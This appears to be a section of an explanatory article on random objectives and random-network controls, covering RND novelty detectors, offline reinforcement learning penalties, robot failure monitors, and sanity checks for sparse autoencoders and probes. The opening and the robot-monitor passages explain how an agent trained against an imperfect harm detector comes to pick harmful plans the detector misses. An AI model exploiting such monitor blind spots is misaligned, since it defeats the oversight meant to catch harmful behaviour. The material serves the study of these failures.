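A proxy that catches nearly all harmful behaviour can still fail completely once an agent trains against it. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 harmful plans that each earn 2 points and many harmless plans that each earn 1. A random proxy detects 99% of the harmful plans, and the agent loses 5 points if it picks one of those. An agent that maximises its score will pick one of the ten or so harmful plans that the proxy misses. It doesn't need to intend to evade detection, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

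Redrawing the random objective helps if each draw misses different plans. If three independent draws each miss 1% of harmful plans, the probability that all three miss a given harmful plan is one in a million. Among 1,000 such plans, the chance that at least one goes undetected is about 0.1%.

But draws from the same distribution share blind spots. In the two-room example, every new set of independent rewards has the same expected signals of 2 and 28.7. Random network distillation (RND) has a similar limitation. Jeong and colleagues prove, for an idealised wide network, that as the number of random outputs grows, the error on an input converges to a value that depends only on the training data and the two kernels. If this value is low for an unfamiliar input, adding more random targets of the same design won't raise it.

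Redrawing the objective during training doesn't avoid the problem either. An agent that can't tell which objective is in use learns to do what scores well on average across the draws, so its behavior still doesn't account for anything that average misses.

Changing the kind of target can change which inputs a detector misses, as with the random waves described earlier. Jeong and colleagues say a good detector has low error within some distance of the data and high error beyond some larger distance. They treat this as a diagnostic rather than a guarantee, because the right way to measure distance depends on the task. For example, two medicine cabinets with different labels may be very close in pixels, even if the task depends on the labels.

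### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

Offline reinforcement learning provides a practical example of training against a random target. An offline agent learns from stored experience and can't try anything out. It may greatly overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. Because it prefers actions with high estimates, it tends to choose the ones it has overestimated most, and so over-optimises its value estimate, which is a proxy.

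One remedy is to use the RND error as a penalty on unfamiliar actions. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists SAC-RND, a method of this kind, among the successful approaches. Because the policy is trained to reduce this penalty, training favors unfamiliar actions whose error happens to be low.

According to Jeong and colleagues, standard RND penalises some of these actions too little. In the robot tests described earlier, several random targets did better than one, and random waves did better still. This is consistent with extra draws helping and a better kernel helping more. However, the tests don't isolate these effects, because the method with several targets also calculates its penalty differently.

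Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Penalization* that existing penalties identify unfamiliar actions inaccurately and can discourage useful ones. Their method trains two diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from data, one on the recorded actions and the other on the recorded states. A large error in removing noise marks an input as unfamiliar. The method predicts where an unfamiliar action would lead and discourages it only if the result looks bad. This step needs an estimate of which outcomes are good, which a measure of unfamiliarity cannot supply. The method did better than earlier ones on a wide range of benchmarks, especially when the recorded data came from poor policies.

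*From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) uses the error in the opposite way. It trains RND on an expert's transitions, then rewards an agent for transitions where the error is low. The information about good behaviour comes from the expert's data, and the random target provides a way to measure how far a transition is from that data. If RND gives a low error to a transition unlike the expert's, the agent receives reward it shouldn't, and training pushes it towards such transitions.

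### Warning signs in robots

RND is on firmer ground when nothing trains against it, as in a monitor that watches a finished robot policy. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, is designed for robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. It combines two signals:

- **Unfamiliar observations:** a predictor learns to copy a random network on observations from successful runs. FIPER adds up its recent errors, since a robot can often recover from one strange observation but not from several in a row.
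- **Uncertain actions:** the policy generates a batch of possible next movements, and FIPER measures how widely they are scattered. A few tight clusters may only mean that there are several good ways to grasp an object.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals exceed their thresholds, because a robot can cope with some unfamiliar scenes. In five simulated and real environments, it predicted failures more accurately and earlier than the methods it was compared with.

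The method sets its thresholds using a small set of successful runs, so it can limit the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures. Requiring both signals to exceed their thresholds also means missing more failures. For example, if each signal independently exceeded its threshold in 10% of successful runs and 90% of failures, requiring both would cut false alarms from 10% to 1% of successful runs but raise missed failures from 10% to 19%. A robot that confidently hands over the wrong bottle from a familiar-looking cabinet might trigger neither signal.

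*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) also trains its monitor on successful runs alone and treats failure as a sequence of unfamiliar inputs. The monitor detected failures faster and more accurately than earlier methods, as FIPER did. In both methods, people decide which runs count as successes, so the training data give the monitor information about what they want, even though FIPER's random target contains none.

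The robot's policy doesn't change in response to the alarms, so there is no selection for failures that the alarms miss. Developers would introduce this selection if they trained the next policy on runs that the monitor had approved.

A detector can still have large blind spots when nothing is searching for them. Choi and Chung set their image detectors to flag 5% of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar images they flagged:

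| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | RND | RND with blurred copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.8% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | LSUN scenes | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | House numbers | 0.1% | 99.1% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1% | 92.6% |
| CelebA faces | House numbers | 6.7% | 99.9% |

The CIFAR-10 detector seems to work fairly well if it is tested only on LSUN. But it flagged fewer than 5% of house numbers, so it did worse than flagging 5% of images at random. The random target isn't the only possible cause of this weakness, because a detector based on an autoencoder, with no random target, flagged only 5% of the house numbers.

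The table's figures for blurred copies come from the tuned version of the method. With the three preset levels of blur, the CIFAR-10 detector flagged 94.4% of house numbers and 82.7% of LSUN scenes.

### Untrained networks as a control

Researchers can also check their tools for looking inside trained networks by running them on untrained ones. If a tool finds as much in an untrained network as in a trained one, its findings are weak evidence about what the trained network learned in training.

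One such tool is the sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, stands for a recognisable concept. Because there are tens of thousands of latents, another language model usually describes them. It reads passages where a latent is active, writes a description, and then tries to use that description to predict where else the latent will be active.

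Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In many settings, automated descriptions of the autoencoders' features were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models.

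Heap and colleagues also tested a trained model in which each occurrence of a token got a new random starting vector, and the accuracy of the descriptions fell almost to chance. An ordinary model, trained or not, gives a token the same starting vector each time it occurs, so its activations contain a record of which tokens are in the text.

A simple equation shows how this record can survive random weights. Let z list the few features present in a piece of text, and let x = Dz be the vector that represents them. A layer with random weights W turns this into

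Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the list z the same. An autoencoder may therefore recover the features of the text even though W contains nothing about language. Real networks also apply non-linear functions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but they did not establish whether this or the preservation of z matters more in language models.

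In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in the random copies they mostly kept responding to one token or a few. Participants in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, argued that the random copies' narrow responses explain the similar scores, because "active on this token" is the easiest description to get right. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines 3.5 million latents from five models and finds that single-token latents are concentrated in the first layer.

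The thread also quotes an earlier test from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), in which Anthropic researchers trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the autoencoder's latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone does. Heap and colleagues don't dispute this, but they argue that an average score can hide the difference.

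The problem can also affect trained models. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* warns that studying activations in isolation tends to find features that describe the activations rather than features the model uses. A reader's comment on it gives an example. Suppose the data lie along a complicated curve, and a layer only rotates them. An autoencoder would split the curve into separate features before and after the rotation, although the layer doesn't use those features. In a related result, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues report that random concepts formed the same geometric shapes that an award-winning paper had found for real categories in a language model.

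Another comment on the Apollo post suggests changing a feature and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. Seeing the expected change is stronger evidence than a good description, but it also needs a random control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version the dictionary was random and fixed. In another it started random, and each direction could move by at most about 37 degrees.

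They then tested whether editing latents could change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings, the fixed random dictionary 0.57 to 0.62, and the partly random one up to 0.78. On the accuracy of descriptions, the partly random version scored 0.88 and the ordinary one 0.90. The partly random dictionary is a weaker control than its name suggests, because 37 degrees leaves it a lot of room to adapt to the data. The fixed dictionary was clearly worse at editing and explained only 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained one.

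Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers see these results as a criticism of current tests rather than a judgment on sparse autoencoders.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general form of this check. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. In a similar demonstration, some activations in a language model with random weights correlated with whether film reviews were positive.

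Correcting for the number of tests removes such flukes. A harder case is a result that is well above chance but no better than the same analysis would give on a random network. The paper recommends repeating the analysis on several random copies. If the trained network outperforms all B copies, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to bring it below 0.05.

The choice of random network also affects the result. In the study by Heap and colleagues, the trained model was more similar to copies with random weights of the same average size and spread as its own than to the network with its actual starting weights.

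### Random labels as a control

Another way to look inside a network is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the network's activations. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the network may represent that distinction, or the probe may have learned it from its own training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to separate these explanations. They gave each distinct word one of 45 grammatical tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, with both real and random tags:

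| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any set of tags, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo.

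The control can also change which of two layers scores higher. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags was wider on the second layer, at 31.4 points compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to using this random task as one. The task gives a word the same tag every time it appears, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. That makes it quite unlike language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

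*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises another difficulty. Its probe, which prompts a language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a network's activations can't help predict random labels. They can if they identify the word, as the activations of an untrained language model can.

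*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help the model when transplanted into a direct answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The study designs its random labels around this shortcut.

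To test whether the probes relied only on position, control probes were trained with the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. The controls could still use position, but their labels no longer matched individual states. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.263 with a Qwen model and 0.284 with a Llama model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The real probes must therefore have picked up something about the states besides their position, though this doesn't establish that the model uses it.
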